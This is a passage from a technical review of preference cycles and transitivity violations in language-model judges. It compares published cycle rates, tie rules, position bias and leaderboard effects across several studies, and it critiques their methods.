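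Pokharel and colleagues had language models decide which of two people should get housing or emergency care first. They found that the cycle rate stayed about constant as the number of cases grew, and they contrast this with the Bradley-Terry prediction. However, they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets from one fixed collection of verdicts. Every triple was equally likely to be drawn, so the average rate would have stayed about constant for any judge, including a Bradley-Terry one.

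Random sampling reduces the number of comparisons needed to estimate the cycle rate. If a developer compares each pair with probability 0.4, about 6.4% of triples have all three comparisons, but the share of cycles among them is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triples. With 30 items, about 260 of the 4,060 triples would be complete.

### The coefficient of consistence

Kendall and Babington Smith also rescaled their count so that 1 means no cycles and 0 means as many as possible. Their coefficient of consistence is

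ζ = 1 − (number of cyclic triples) / (largest possible number)

For n items, the largest possible number of cyclic triples is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. With three items, the only triple can be cyclic. With four items, at most 2 of the 4 triples can be, and with eight, at most 20 of 56. As n grows, the maximum approaches a quarter of all triples, which is also the average share when a coin flip decides each comparison.

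As a result, the same coefficient means different things for different set sizes. A coin-flipping judge averages 0.75 with three responses, 0.30 with eight and 0.03 with a hundred. If 10% of triples are cyclic, the coefficient is 0.90 on average with three responses, 0.72 with eight and about 0.61 with a hundred. Pokharel and colleagues show that if the cycle rate stays at r, the coefficient falls towards 1 − 4r as the set grows.

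The 30% cycle rate on Mistral Small's worst document means that 17 of 56 triples are cyclic. That is more than the 14 a coin-flipping judge would average and close to the maximum of 20, and it gives a coefficient of 0.15.

The coefficient doesn't measure whether a judge would produce the same ranking again. Pokharel and colleagues compared three small open models on four data sets. On all four, Llama 3 8B had the highest coefficient but Qwen2.5 7B produced the most repeatable rankings, even though Qwen's coefficient was the lowest on three.

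### Counting ties as violations

Some studies let a judge declare a tie, or treat close results as ties, which creates new kinds of inconsistency. Suppose A beats B, C beats D, and the other four pairs are ties. In each of the four triples, one response beats another while both tie with the third, so no ranking fits, even one that allows ties. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that all four triples can be inconsistent in this way, compared with at most two when there are no ties. The coefficient of consistence would be −1 if it were still calculated with a maximum of two.

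*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) counts such patterns together with cycles. It treats a probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and reports the percentage of prompts on which the verdicts on three chatbots are "non-transitive". Three comparisons with three possible results each can produce 27 patterns. Thirteen fit a ranking with ties and 14 don't, but only two of the 14 are cycles. A judge that chose among win, tie and loss at random would be non-transitive 52% of the time and cyclic 7% of the time. Six of the other non-transitive patterns have one win and two ties, which a scalar reward model with a tie margin can also produce.

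The printed list of 14 patterns also seems to contain two misprints. One entry has B beating A and C, and A beating C, which is an ordinary ranking. If B and C tied instead, the pattern would be a violation, and it is missing from the list. The same change would explain the other faulty entry.

The tie rule can change which judge looks better. For three chatbots of similar quality, Xu and colleagues report violations on 8.5% of prompts when GPT-4-Turbo is the judge and 20.9% when GPT-3.5-Turbo is. Without the tie rule, the rates fall to 2.9% and 2.0%. GPT-3.5-Turbo has a strong position bias, so averaging its verdicts over both answer orders leaves many probabilities near 0.5, which the rule turns into ties.

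### A soft score for departures from Bradley-Terry

A hard count treats a judge that gives A a 49% chance against C the same as one that gives A no chance at all. To capture the difference, Xu and colleagues introduced a score called Soft Non-Transitivity Deviation. It uses Bradley-Terry to predict each of the three win rates from the other two, then averages the Jensen-Shannon divergences between the predicted and observed rates. The divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms.

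The zero-sum condition gives s(A, B) = s(A, C) − s(B, C), so the predicted probability that A beats B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A, C) − s(B, C))))

Xu and colleagues' printed formula lacks the minus sign in the exponent, so it gives the probability that B beats A. Suppose A beats C 90% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The odds are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so A should beat B with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. The printed formula gives 14%. The slip probably didn't affect the published results. Xu and colleagues report a soft score of 0.0004 for average win rates among 20 chatbots, but with the wrong sign a single 70% win rate would typically produce a divergence of about 0.08.

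Even when computed correctly, the soft score measures departure from Bradley-Terry, which is only one of many transitive models. Cattelan describes an older one, Thurstone's 1927 model, which also uses the difference between two scores but converts it to a probability with the normal curve instead of the logistic curve. Suppose a judge follows Thurstone's model and scores A one unit above B and B one unit above C. It prefers A to B and B to C 84.1% of the time each, and A to C 97.7% of the time. From the first two rates, Bradley-Terry predicts 96.6% for the third, so the judge's soft score is above zero even though it has a single score for every response and no cyclic preferences.

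The table shows soft scores for several invented judges, calculated with natural logarithms.

| Judge | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Preferences form a cycle? | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | No | 0 |
| Thurstone | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.977 | No | 0.0019 |
| Slight cycle | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | Yes | 0.0018 |
| Strong cycle | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.16 |
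| Confident and transitive | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | No | 0.13 |

The judge in the last row gives each verdict a probability of 99%, and its verdicts all fit a single order. Its score is nearly as high as the strong cycle's because Bradley-Terry can't fit three equally confident verdicts. If A beats C by as much as B does, the model predicts an even contest between A and B, even though the judge gives A a 99% chance of winning. Language model judges often give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so this case matters in practice. GPT-4-Turbo's average soft scores in the four comparisons by Xu and colleagues were between 0.11 and 0.14, which a judge can reach without any cycles.

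## Cycle rates measured in language model judges

Published violation rates for language model judges range from 0% to 67%, mostly because researchers count different things. Some count only cycles, some also count patterns that contain ties, and some report the share of prompts with at least one cycle instead of the share of triples that form one.

### Cycles on single prompts

Xu and colleagues ran the most detailed of these studies. They used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions that includes information searches and coding problems. Its leaderboard ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a single baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. Xu and colleagues took the stored answers of 20 chatbots and had GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo each compare them.

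The judge reads an instruction and two answers, labelled m and M, and replies with the label of the one it prefers. The researchers recorded the probability the judge gave each label, not just its reply. They asked about each pair four times, twice in each order, and averaged the results.

They then picked four triples of chatbots by AlpacaEval win rate. One triple has wide gaps (GPT-4o at 51%, Qwen1.5 72B at 27% and Mistral 7B at 15%), and another has narrow gaps (Qwen1.5 72B at 27%, Claude 3 Sonnet at 26% and GPT-4 at 22%). The other two have one wide gap and one narrow gap. The table gives the share of the 805 instructions on which the judge's three preferences broke transitivity. "With ties" applies their tie rule (0.475 to 0.525) and counts every pattern that fits no ranking. "Cycles only" drops the rule, so every pair has a winner.

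| Gaps between the three chatbots | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, wide | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Wide, narrow | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Narrow, wide | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Narrow, narrow | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

The headline results are the "with ties" figures, for which the chance rate is 52%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is 21% to 23%. For cycles alone, its rate is at most 2%, compared with the 25% that coin flips produce.

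The model's low cycle rate doesn't make it a good judge. On over 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences reversed when the order of the answers was swapped. Xu and colleagues suspect that the preferences left after averaging the two orders come from other fixed biases, such as favoring longer answers, which produce few cycles even when they have little to do with quality.

GPT-4-Turbo behaves more as one would hope, with violations most common when the three chatbots are close in strength. This pattern holds across all triples of the 20 chatbots. Strict cycles are still rare, occurring on 2 of 805 instructions for the triple most spread out in strength and on 23 for the closest.

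### Position bias

Xu and colleagues split the instructions into two groups to see how much the order of the answers matters. An instruction is "consistent" if all three preferences stay on the same side of 0.5 when the answers swap places, and "ambiguous" otherwise. For GPT-4-Turbo and the closest triple, 217 of the 805 instructions were consistent. One of those produced a cycle (0.5%), compared with 22 of the 588 ambiguous ones (3.7%).

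Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes to cycles but isn't their only cause, since a few occur without it. The contribution of position bias is hard to establish from this split. When one answer to an instruction is plainly better, judgments tend to be both consistent and free of cycles, so the two groups also differ in how hard the comparisons are. For this triple and the standard prompt, the evidence that cycles occur without position bias comes from a single instruction.

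The usual remedy is to average over both orders. Compared with showing each pair in one random order, averaging cut GPT-4-Turbo's violations, including patterns with ties, by 17% to 44% in relative terms, depending on the triple. The reduction was smallest for the closest triple, where the rate fell from roughly 10% of instructions to 8.5%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging raised the rate slightly because it turned many pairs into ties.

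Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found a similar link in six smaller judges, which compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality. They showed each pair in both orders and treated a changed verdict as a tie. Across the 12 combinations of judge and data set, the share of triples that broke transitivity had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of changed verdicts. Gemma 3 4B, the least consistent judge, kept its verdict on only 22% of the readability pairs and broke transitivity on 27% of triples. Ministral 3 14B kept its verdict on 84% of pairs and broke transitivity on 5% of triples. Much of the correlation comes from the method, because every changed verdict becomes a tie and nearly all the violations contain ties.

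Position matters most when the comparator is unsure. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tests JEV, a comparator, against language models on political science material. JEV compared 27,367 pairs of statements in both orders. When it gave its chosen option a probability below 50%, which is possible because it can also call a tie, swapping the statements changed the winner 37% of the time. The winner changed 11% of the time when the probability was between 50% and 70%, and 1.4% of the time when it was between 70% and 85%. It never changed in the 12,103 pairs where the probability was above 95%.

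### Prompts that helped or hurt

Xu and colleagues also tried to reduce violations by rewording the judge's prompt. They tested six versions with GPT-4-Turbo on the closest triple. Some asked for a short explanation before the verdict, some allowed ties, and some supplied a checklist of yes-or-no questions that GPT-4-Turbo had written for that instruction. Figures in the table are counts out of 805 instructions.

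| Prompt | Not affected by answer order | Violations with the tie rule | Violations without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict only, with checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Explanation first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Explanation first, with checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Explanation first, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Explanation first, with checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

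With the checklist, violations occurred on four fewer of the 805 instructions and the number of cycles didn't change, so the checklist may have had no effect, though Xu and colleagues say it slightly reduces violations. When the judge also gave explanations, there were more violations with the checklist than without it.

Asking the judge to explain its choices had a larger and more surprising effect. It made the judge less sensitive to answer order but doubled its violations under either way of counting. Xu and colleagues suggest that explaining brings out the judge's own criteria, which may shift between comparisons or conflict with the checklist. Averaging over the two answer orders may also contribute. A judge that has just argued for an answer tends to give it a probability close to 1. If it argues for the other answer when the order changes, the two probabilities average to almost exactly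 0.5, and the pair becomes a tie or gets a winner by a tiny margin.

Allowing ties made the results even worse. The last column is harder to interpret for those two prompts, because a judge that can declare a tie can break transitivity without a cycle, even when the researchers don't apply a tie rule of their own. All six results come from one judge and the same three chatbots.

### Rankings of whole chatbots

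Leaderboards compare chatbots across all prompts, so cycles in average preferences matter more for a leaderboard than cycles on single prompts. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over the 805 instructions, none of the 1,140 possible triples among the 20 chatbots was a cycle.

Keeping only one of the four calls for each comparison, chosen at random, did produce a cycle in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B. The soft score for the table of win rates was tiny in both cases, averaging 0.00054 over 50 such random draws, compared with 0.00040 when all four calls were used.

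A judge with no cycles in its average preferences between chatbots can still have cycles on single prompts, because cycles that run in different directions on different prompts cancel out in the average. Conversely, a judge that ranks responses consistently on every prompt can still produce a cycle between chatbots overall, as with the three reward models that voted on three responses.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles at this level, but they found departures from the Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley-Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo should win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. This gap alone isn't worrying, because with 805 instructions each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, and win rates averaged over many prompts needn't follow Bradley-Terry even if the judge follows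 it on every prompt.

Small departures of this kind can still reorder a leaderboard. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 chatbots in turn as the baseline and ranked all 20 by their win rates against it. Only four of the 20 had the same rank under every baseline, and on average 61% kept their rank between any two baselines.

This reshuffling can happen without a cycle. Suppose A beats B 52% of the time, A beats C 70% of the time, and B beats C 72% of the time. There is no cycle because A is preferred to both B and C, but a leaderboard with C as the baseline puts B first. Sampling error would also cause some reshuffling. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, Qwen1.5 72B and Claude 3 Sonnet are less than one percentage point apart, a difference of about seven instructions. Xu and colleagues don't estimate how many ranks would have changed from sampling error alone, so the 20% figure can't be read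 as a measure of intransitivity.

Their remedy is to compare every chatbot with every other in a round robin, fit Bradley-Terry scores to the judge's probabilities, and rank the chatbots by score. They checked this ranking against Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking, which is based on human votes. They also tried both methods with a correction for answer length, which an existing version of AlpacaEval uses to offset the judge's preference for long answers.

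| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena (Kendall) | Pairs of chatbots in the wrong order, of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round robin | 68.4% | 30 |
| Fixed baseline, corrected for length | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round robin, corrected for length | 86.3% | 13 |

The round robin puts four or five more pairs in the right order, and the length correction fixes 17 or 18. For example, Yi 34B is 17th on Chatbot Arena, 8th in the round robin, and 14th in the round robin after the length correction. On this benchmark, a consistent bias towards long answers, which counting cycles would not have revealed, distorted the ranking much more than the choice of baseline did.

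A full round robin of 20 chatbots takes about 612,000 calls to the judge, because each of the 190 pairings covers 805 instructions at four calls per comparison. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a tournament with fewer pairings. A new chatbot first meets a random opponent to get a provisional score, then repeatedly meets the remaining opponent with the closest score. Adding a chatbot to a leaderboard of 20 takes about five pairings instead of 19. The resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost exactly as well as those from the full round robin.

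### Triples and documents

Gupta and Kumar took their 30 documents, with eight summaries each, from SummEval, a data set of machine-written summaries with human ratings. Four judges compared every pair of summaries for each document on four criteria. They made each comparison three times and could not declare a tie, for a total of 40,320 calls. Three repetitions can't be split evenly between the two answer orders, so position bias may have affected some verdicts.

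Each cell in the table gives the share of triples that are cyclic, followed by the share of documents with at least one cycle.

| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8%, 33% | 1.2%, 37% | 3.3%, 67% | 1.1%, 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2%, 50% | 2.5%, 57% | 2.4%, 60% | 2.3%, 50% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1%, 50% | 3.6%, 63% | 3.4%, 53% | 2.9%, 53% |
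| GPT-4o mini | 1.4%, 47% | 1.3%, 43% | 2.6%, 53% | 2.0%, 53% |

One of Gupta and Kumar's main conclusions is that the criterion matters more than the judge. They base this partly on a separate analysis of the scores the judges gave to single summaries. But the cycle rate per triple varies more by judge than by criterion. Averaged over the judges, it ranges from 2.1% for relevance to 2.9% for fluency. Averaged over the criteria, it ranges from 1.6% for Llama to 3.5% for Mistral. The document shares vary somewhat more by criterion, but each share is based on 30 documents and has a standard error of about nine points.

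The gap between the two numbers in each cell is mostly to be expected with 56 triples per document. If every triple had the same chance of being cyclic, independently of the others, a rate of 0.8% would put at least one cycle in 36% of documents, and a rate of 4.1% would put one in 90%. For coherence, Llama's 33% is close to the expected 36%, while Mistral's 50% is far below the expected 90%.

Triples aren't independent, because they share verdicts, and one wrong verdict can create several cycles. A judge with the same error rate on every pair would therefore have its cycles bunched in fewer documents than if triples were independent, about 16% of documents at a cycle rate of 0.8% and about 60% at 4.1%. Llama's cycles are more scattered than this, with about 13 cyclic triples spread over ten documents and never more than two in one document, as one would expect if its mistakes fell between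 summaries of similar quality. Mistral's are more bunched, with about 69 cyclic triples in 15 documents, 17 of them in a single document. Gupta and Kumar's warning that a low average can hide a few very inconsistent documents therefore fits Mistral's results but not Llama's.

They also tested whether removing the cycles gives a better ranking of the eight systems. Their repair method reverses the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle. Agreement with the human ranking can be expressed as the number of the 28 pairs of systems in the wrong order.

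| Judge | Wrong pairs, ranking by share of wins | Wrong pairs, after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5 | 5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 5 |

The repair gained one pair with one judge, lost one with another, and changed nothing with the other two. When fewer than 5% of triples are cyclic, there is little to repair, whatever produced the cycles. The test is therefore too weak to support Gupta and Kumar's conclusion that the violations are "sparse noise rather than systematic directional bias." Mistral's result is more informative. The model got 13 of 28 pairs wrong, which is close to guessing, and making its verdicts transitive didn't help because they had little to do with the human ratings.

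### Long answers and the missing human rate

The highest rates of strict cycles come from *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), which assembled 1.3 million human preferences between pairs of long answers to questions and tested three language models as judges. The study took each judge's majority verdict from three runs of every comparison at temperature zero. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 Scout in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%.

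It isn't clear what these are percentages of. Jahan and colleagues don't report how many triples they tested or how they chose them. They do say that some triples are "not testable." If the judge prefers B to both A and C, any verdict on A against C fits a ranking, so that triple can't reveal a cycle. Half of all triples are like this when the verdicts are random. If the researchers left them out of the total, a judge choosing at random would have a cycle rate of 50% instead of 25%, and the rates for the three judges should be roughly halved, to about 2%, 6% and 8%, before comparing them with rates from other studies.

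Jahan and colleagues don't give a cycle rate for people, although the data set consists of human preferences. Most of the data couldn't be used to measure one, because about 96% of the pairs come from a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts in which an answer counts as preferred if it was posted later than another and still received a higher score. If answer A is later and higher-scoring than B, and B is later and higher-scoring than C, then A is also later and higher-scoring than C. These preferences are therefore always transitive, even if the individual voters would have disagreed or had cyclic preferences.

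The judges' cycle rates also had little to do with how often they agreed with people. GPT-4o picked the human-preferred answer 69% of the time, and the other two judges did so 68% of the time, although their cycle rates were about three times as high as GPT-4o's. A simple statistical model also reached 68%. It rates each answer on nine qualities, such as completeness and coherence, and adds up the ratings with fixed weights. This in effect gives each answer a single score, so the model can't produce a cycle.

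The two judges with more cycles were more sensitive to position, as in the other studies. When the answers swapped places, Gemini's accuracy fell by 2.0 points and Llama's by 1.7, while GPT-4o's rose by 0.5.

### Newer judges and trained reward models

Brocai and Becker tested six judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, which date from 2026. All six had a cycle rate of 0.0% on both the readability texts and the essays. The rate for all violations, including ties, was between 4% and 29%.

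The zero cycle rates are weaker evidence of transitivity than they look. Since a changed verdict counts as a tie, a cycle requires the judge to give the same verdict in both orders on all three pairs. A judge that chose at random would tie on half of its pairs, and only 3% of its triples would be cycles, compared with 25% if ties were impossible. The samples also seem small. Brocai and Becker don't state the number of triples, but their percentages are consistent with 243 for the readability texts and 225 for the essays. At those sizes, a judge with a true cycle rate of 1% would show no cycles about one time in ten.

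People had rated every text in the study, so Brocai and Becker could check whether judges with fewer violations also produce better rankings. Violations correlated with ranking accuracy at −0.61 over the 12 combinations, which wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma 3 4B had by far the most violations but matched the human ranking of the readability texts about as well as GPT-5.4 nano did. Brocai and Becker chose small models because larger ones hit a ceiling on these texts, so we can't infer from their results how the strongest judges of 2026 behave.

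*JEV versus LLMs* reports the largest complete count of cycles, from a round robin of 80 responses judged by JEV. Of the 82,160 triples, 639 (0.78%) were cycles, which gives a coefficient of consistence of 0.97. In a separate set of 11,841 ordered triples, weak stochastic transitivity held 98% of the time and strong stochastic transitivity 80%. JEV was therefore much more reliable about which response was better than about how much better it was.

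*TrustJudge* (2025) counts a violation whenever A beats B and B beats C, but A loses to or ties with C. According to Brocai and Becker, most of the violations it found also involve ties (85% to 90%), and more capable judges weren't always more consistent. Pokharel and colleagues, by contrast, cite several further studies of cycles, including one on rankings of 100 text passages, as showing that intransitivity is common and worse in weaker judges. Between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the claim about weaker judges holds only if ties count as violations. GPT-3.5-Turbo had fewer strict cycles than GPT-4-Turbo on two of the four triples.

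All these judges are general-purpose models or, in JEV's case, a comparator for research data. Published cycle rates for trained pairwise preference models and generative reward models are hard to find, although developers use such models to produce training signals. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes a generative reward model trained on people's judgements of how well two responses protect private information. The model writes a short line of reasoning, marks whether each response leaks private information, and gives a preference between −2 and +2. During reinforcement learning, it compares every pair in a group of sampled responses. With eight responses, that would be 28 comparisons covering 56 complete triples, so developers who train this way could count cycles without extra calls to the model.

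### The rates side by side

The last column of the table gives the cycle rate that random verdicts would produce under the same way of counting. Where a study allows ties, that rate depends on how often a random judge would tie. The random rate for the counts by Xu and colleagues is based on equal chances of a win, tie and loss, and the one for the counts by Brocai and Becker is based on a fair coin flip in each order.

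| Study and judge | Unit of the rate | What counts | Rate | Random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Prompts, with one triple of chatbots | Cycles and patterns with ties | 4.0–8.5% | 52% |
| Same, GPT-4-Turbo | Prompts, with one triple of chatbots | Cycles | 0.2–2.9% | 25% |
| Same, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Prompts, with one triple of chatbots | Cycles and patterns with ties | 20.9–22.9% | 52% |
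| Same, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Prompts, with one triple of chatbots | Cycles | 0.2–2.0% | 25% |
| Same, GPT-4-Turbo | Triples of chatbots, averaged over 805 prompts | Cycles | 0 of 1,140 | 25% |
| Gupta and Kumar, four judges | Triples of summaries | Cycles | 0.8–4.1% | 25% |
| Same, four judges | Documents, with eight summaries each | At least one cycle | 33–67% | Over 99.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues, GPT-4o | Triples of answers, possibly only testable ones | Cycles | 4.7% | 25% or 50% |
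| Same, Llama 4 Scout | Same | Cycles | 12.2% | 25% or 50% |
| Same, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same | Cycles | 15.3% | 25% or 50% |
| Brocai and Becker, six small judges | Triples of school texts or essays | Cycles | 0.0% | 3% |
| Same, six small judges | Triples of school texts or essays | Cycles and patterns with ties | 3.6–29.3% | 59% |
| *JEV versus LLMs*, JEV | Triples of responses | Cycles | 0.78% | 25% |

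## Whether a judge's cycles come from noise, near-ties or several criteria

Strict cycles made up between 0% and 15% of triples in the studies of language model judges, but these rates don't show which of three main explanations applies. A judge may have one consistent ranking and make random errors. It may have almost no preference between responses of similar quality, so that small influences decide the verdict. Or it may apply several criteria, each consistent by itself, that conflict with one another. Only the third would make a cycle a stable feature of the judge's preferences.

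### What each explanation predicts

Cycles caused by random error should disappear when a developer collects many verdicts on each pair and takes the majority. Cycles caused by near-ties should occur mostly among responses of similar quality. Cycles caused by the judge's use of several criteria should persist in the same direction under repeated sampling.

A judge that uses several criteria can produce a cycle in two ways. It may, in effect, draw one of several consistent rankings at random for each comparison. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle, so the three win rates can't add up to more than 2, and the responses can't all beat the next one more than two-thirds of the time. Or the criterion may depend on the pair being compared, as in the wine-stain example. The win rates then have no such limit, and the same cycle can appear on every run.

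The table shows four invented judges. "Runs with a cycle" assumes one independent verdict per pair.

| Judge | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A | Runs with a cycle | Cycles in one direction against the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error around one ranking | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 11% | Equal |
| Near-ties | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 25% | Equal |
| Three rankings drawn at random | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 33% | 8 to 1 |
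| Criterion depends on the pair | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 86% | About 6,900 to 1 |

Majority voting would eventually give the first two judges the ranking A, B, C, but the near-tie judge would need a lot of votes, because a win rate of 52% is two standard errors from 50% only after about 2,500 verdicts on a pair. A cycle that persists across ten reruns may therefore still come from near-ties.

Cycles among close responses don't rule out several criteria as the cause. A minor criterion such as friendliness tends to decide a comparison only when the major ones come out about even, so a judge that weighs several criteria would also produce most of its cycles there.

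### Inconsistency on close pairs

Brocai and Becker argue that much of the inconsistency in judges is what a good judge should produce. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log probabilities of a verdict and its reverse differ by the gap between the two responses' scores. With a gap of 0.1, the better response wins only 52% of the time. With a gap of 3, it wins 95% of the time, so a reversal is strong evidence of a mistake. A calibrated judge, whose win probabilities match the true gaps, will therefore contradict itself often on close pairs and rarely on pairs with large gaps.

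In a simulation, every judge agrees with a simulated human on exactly 60% of pairs, and the judges differ only in which pairs they disagree on. Judges that disagree mostly on distant pairs recover the human's ranking much less accurately than those that disagree mostly on close pairs.

Their experiment with six small judges on 200 school texts and 200 student essays shows the expected pattern. Excluding Gemma 3 4B, the judges kept their verdict when the texts swapped places on 57% to 78% of the closest quarter of pairs, and on 84% to 97% of the most distant quarter. Consistency on the distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well a judge recovered the human ranking, while consistency on the close pairs correlated at only 0.25, which wasn't statistically significant.

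This supports the near-tie explanation for inconsistency in general, but less directly for cycles. Brocai and Becker broke down changed verdicts by the gap between the texts, but did not do the same for transitivity violations, and none of their judges produced a strict cycle. In most of the violations, A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, which can happen when a judge gives each text a single score and treats small differences as ties.

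The changed verdicts weren't random either. The four open-weight judges ran deterministically, so repeating a prompt would have given the same answer. All of Gemma 3 4B's changed verdicts favoured the text that came first. Position bias settled its near-ties. Averaging over both orders removes that bias, but repeated sampling in one order doesn't.

Close pairs don't explain all of the inconsistency. Even on the quarter of pairs furthest apart in human ratings, the five better judges changed 3% to 16% of their verdicts, and Gemma 3 4B changed about half. Brocai and Becker think that these judges treat as close some pairs that people rank far apart.

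### Violations that depend on the tie rule

Most of the violations reported in *TrustJudge* involve ties, and an experiment in the paper shows how much the definition of a tie matters.

The experiment uses responses to 580 prompts from two chatbot benchmarks. In the standard method, the judge compares each pair in both orders, and the pair counts as a tie if the two verdicts disagree. The alternative adds the judge's probabilities for each outcome (win, tie or loss) across the two orders and takes the outcome with the largest total. The table gives the share of sets of four responses that contain at least one transitivity violation, including violations that involve ties.

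| Judge | Disagreement counts as a tie | Most probable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 44.6% | 11.4% |

Changing the rule removed roughly three-quarters of the violations without any change to the judges, so most of the violations the standard method counts come from how it creates ties. The method records a tie when swapping the answers reverses the verdict. If a judge has a strong position bias, this may happen even when one answer is clearly better, so a tie doesn't necessarily mean that the responses were close in quality.

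If random error caused all the violations, more capable judges should have fewer of them, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Brocai and Becker's study, the larger of two models from the same family had fewer violations in all six comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, however, Gemma 2 9B was more consistent than Gemma 2 27B. The distilled DeepSeek model, built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained to reason, had more than twice as many violations as the original Llama model. *TrustJudge* suggests that training on mathematics damaged the distilled model's ability to judge.

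Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes language models' choices more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a study by Tak and colleagues that tested language models on the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, including transitivity. Violations were widespread, but models that used additional reasoning tokens had substantially fewer. In a study by Xu and colleagues, asking GPT-4-Turbo to explain its choice first doubled its violations.

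### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a single language model can contain several consistent rankings. They had seven open-weight models compare all 1,225 pairs in each of four sets of 50 items. Two sets have correct answers (which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life), and two call for judgement (which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should hit). The models compared each pair repeatedly, in both orders and under four prompt wordings, and had to choose one item each time.

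The first test asks whether noise around a single ranking could explain the results:

1. Rank the items by their average win rate.
2. For every triple, measure how far the top item's win rate against the bottom one falls short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires, and average the shortfalls.
3. Simulate 1,000 data sets in which the probability of a win depends only on the gap between the two items' average win rates.
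4. Compare the real average shortfall with the simulated ones.

The observed shortfall was larger than noise would produce for nearly every model and task. It remained larger when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and order fixed, so changes in wording or order don't fully explain the excess. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

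The test by Chawla and colleagues supports the claim that no single scale with the same noise for every item can explain the choices. Their conclusion that no single ordering can explain them goes further than this. The earlier example with win rates of 70%, 80% and 60% would fail the test but fits a single ranking. Some of the violations are cycles, however. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, by a wide margin, the old woman rather than the athlete.

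They then fitted a model with up to five rankings. For each comparison, it draws ranking k with probability w(k), and then either flips a coin, with probability α(k), or follows the Bradley-Terry formula with that ranking's scores:

P(A beats B) = Σ w(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + e^(−(r_k(A) − r_k(B))))]

The effective number of rankings summarises a fit. It is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. For example, human answers to the car dilemmas split into three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of 2.6.

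The effective number was clearly above 1 in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and task, although Chawla and colleagues flag four of those fits as unreliable. When they fitted the model to four-fifths of the pairs and predicted the rest, predictions from several rankings were at least as accurate as those from one in most combinations. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

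That last result makes the number of rankings hard to interpret. OLMo 3 7B has an effective 4.9 rankings for cities, close to the maximum of five, and five of the seven models have more than one for jokes. If the extra rankings barely improve predictions, they may be fitting noise in the data. On simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

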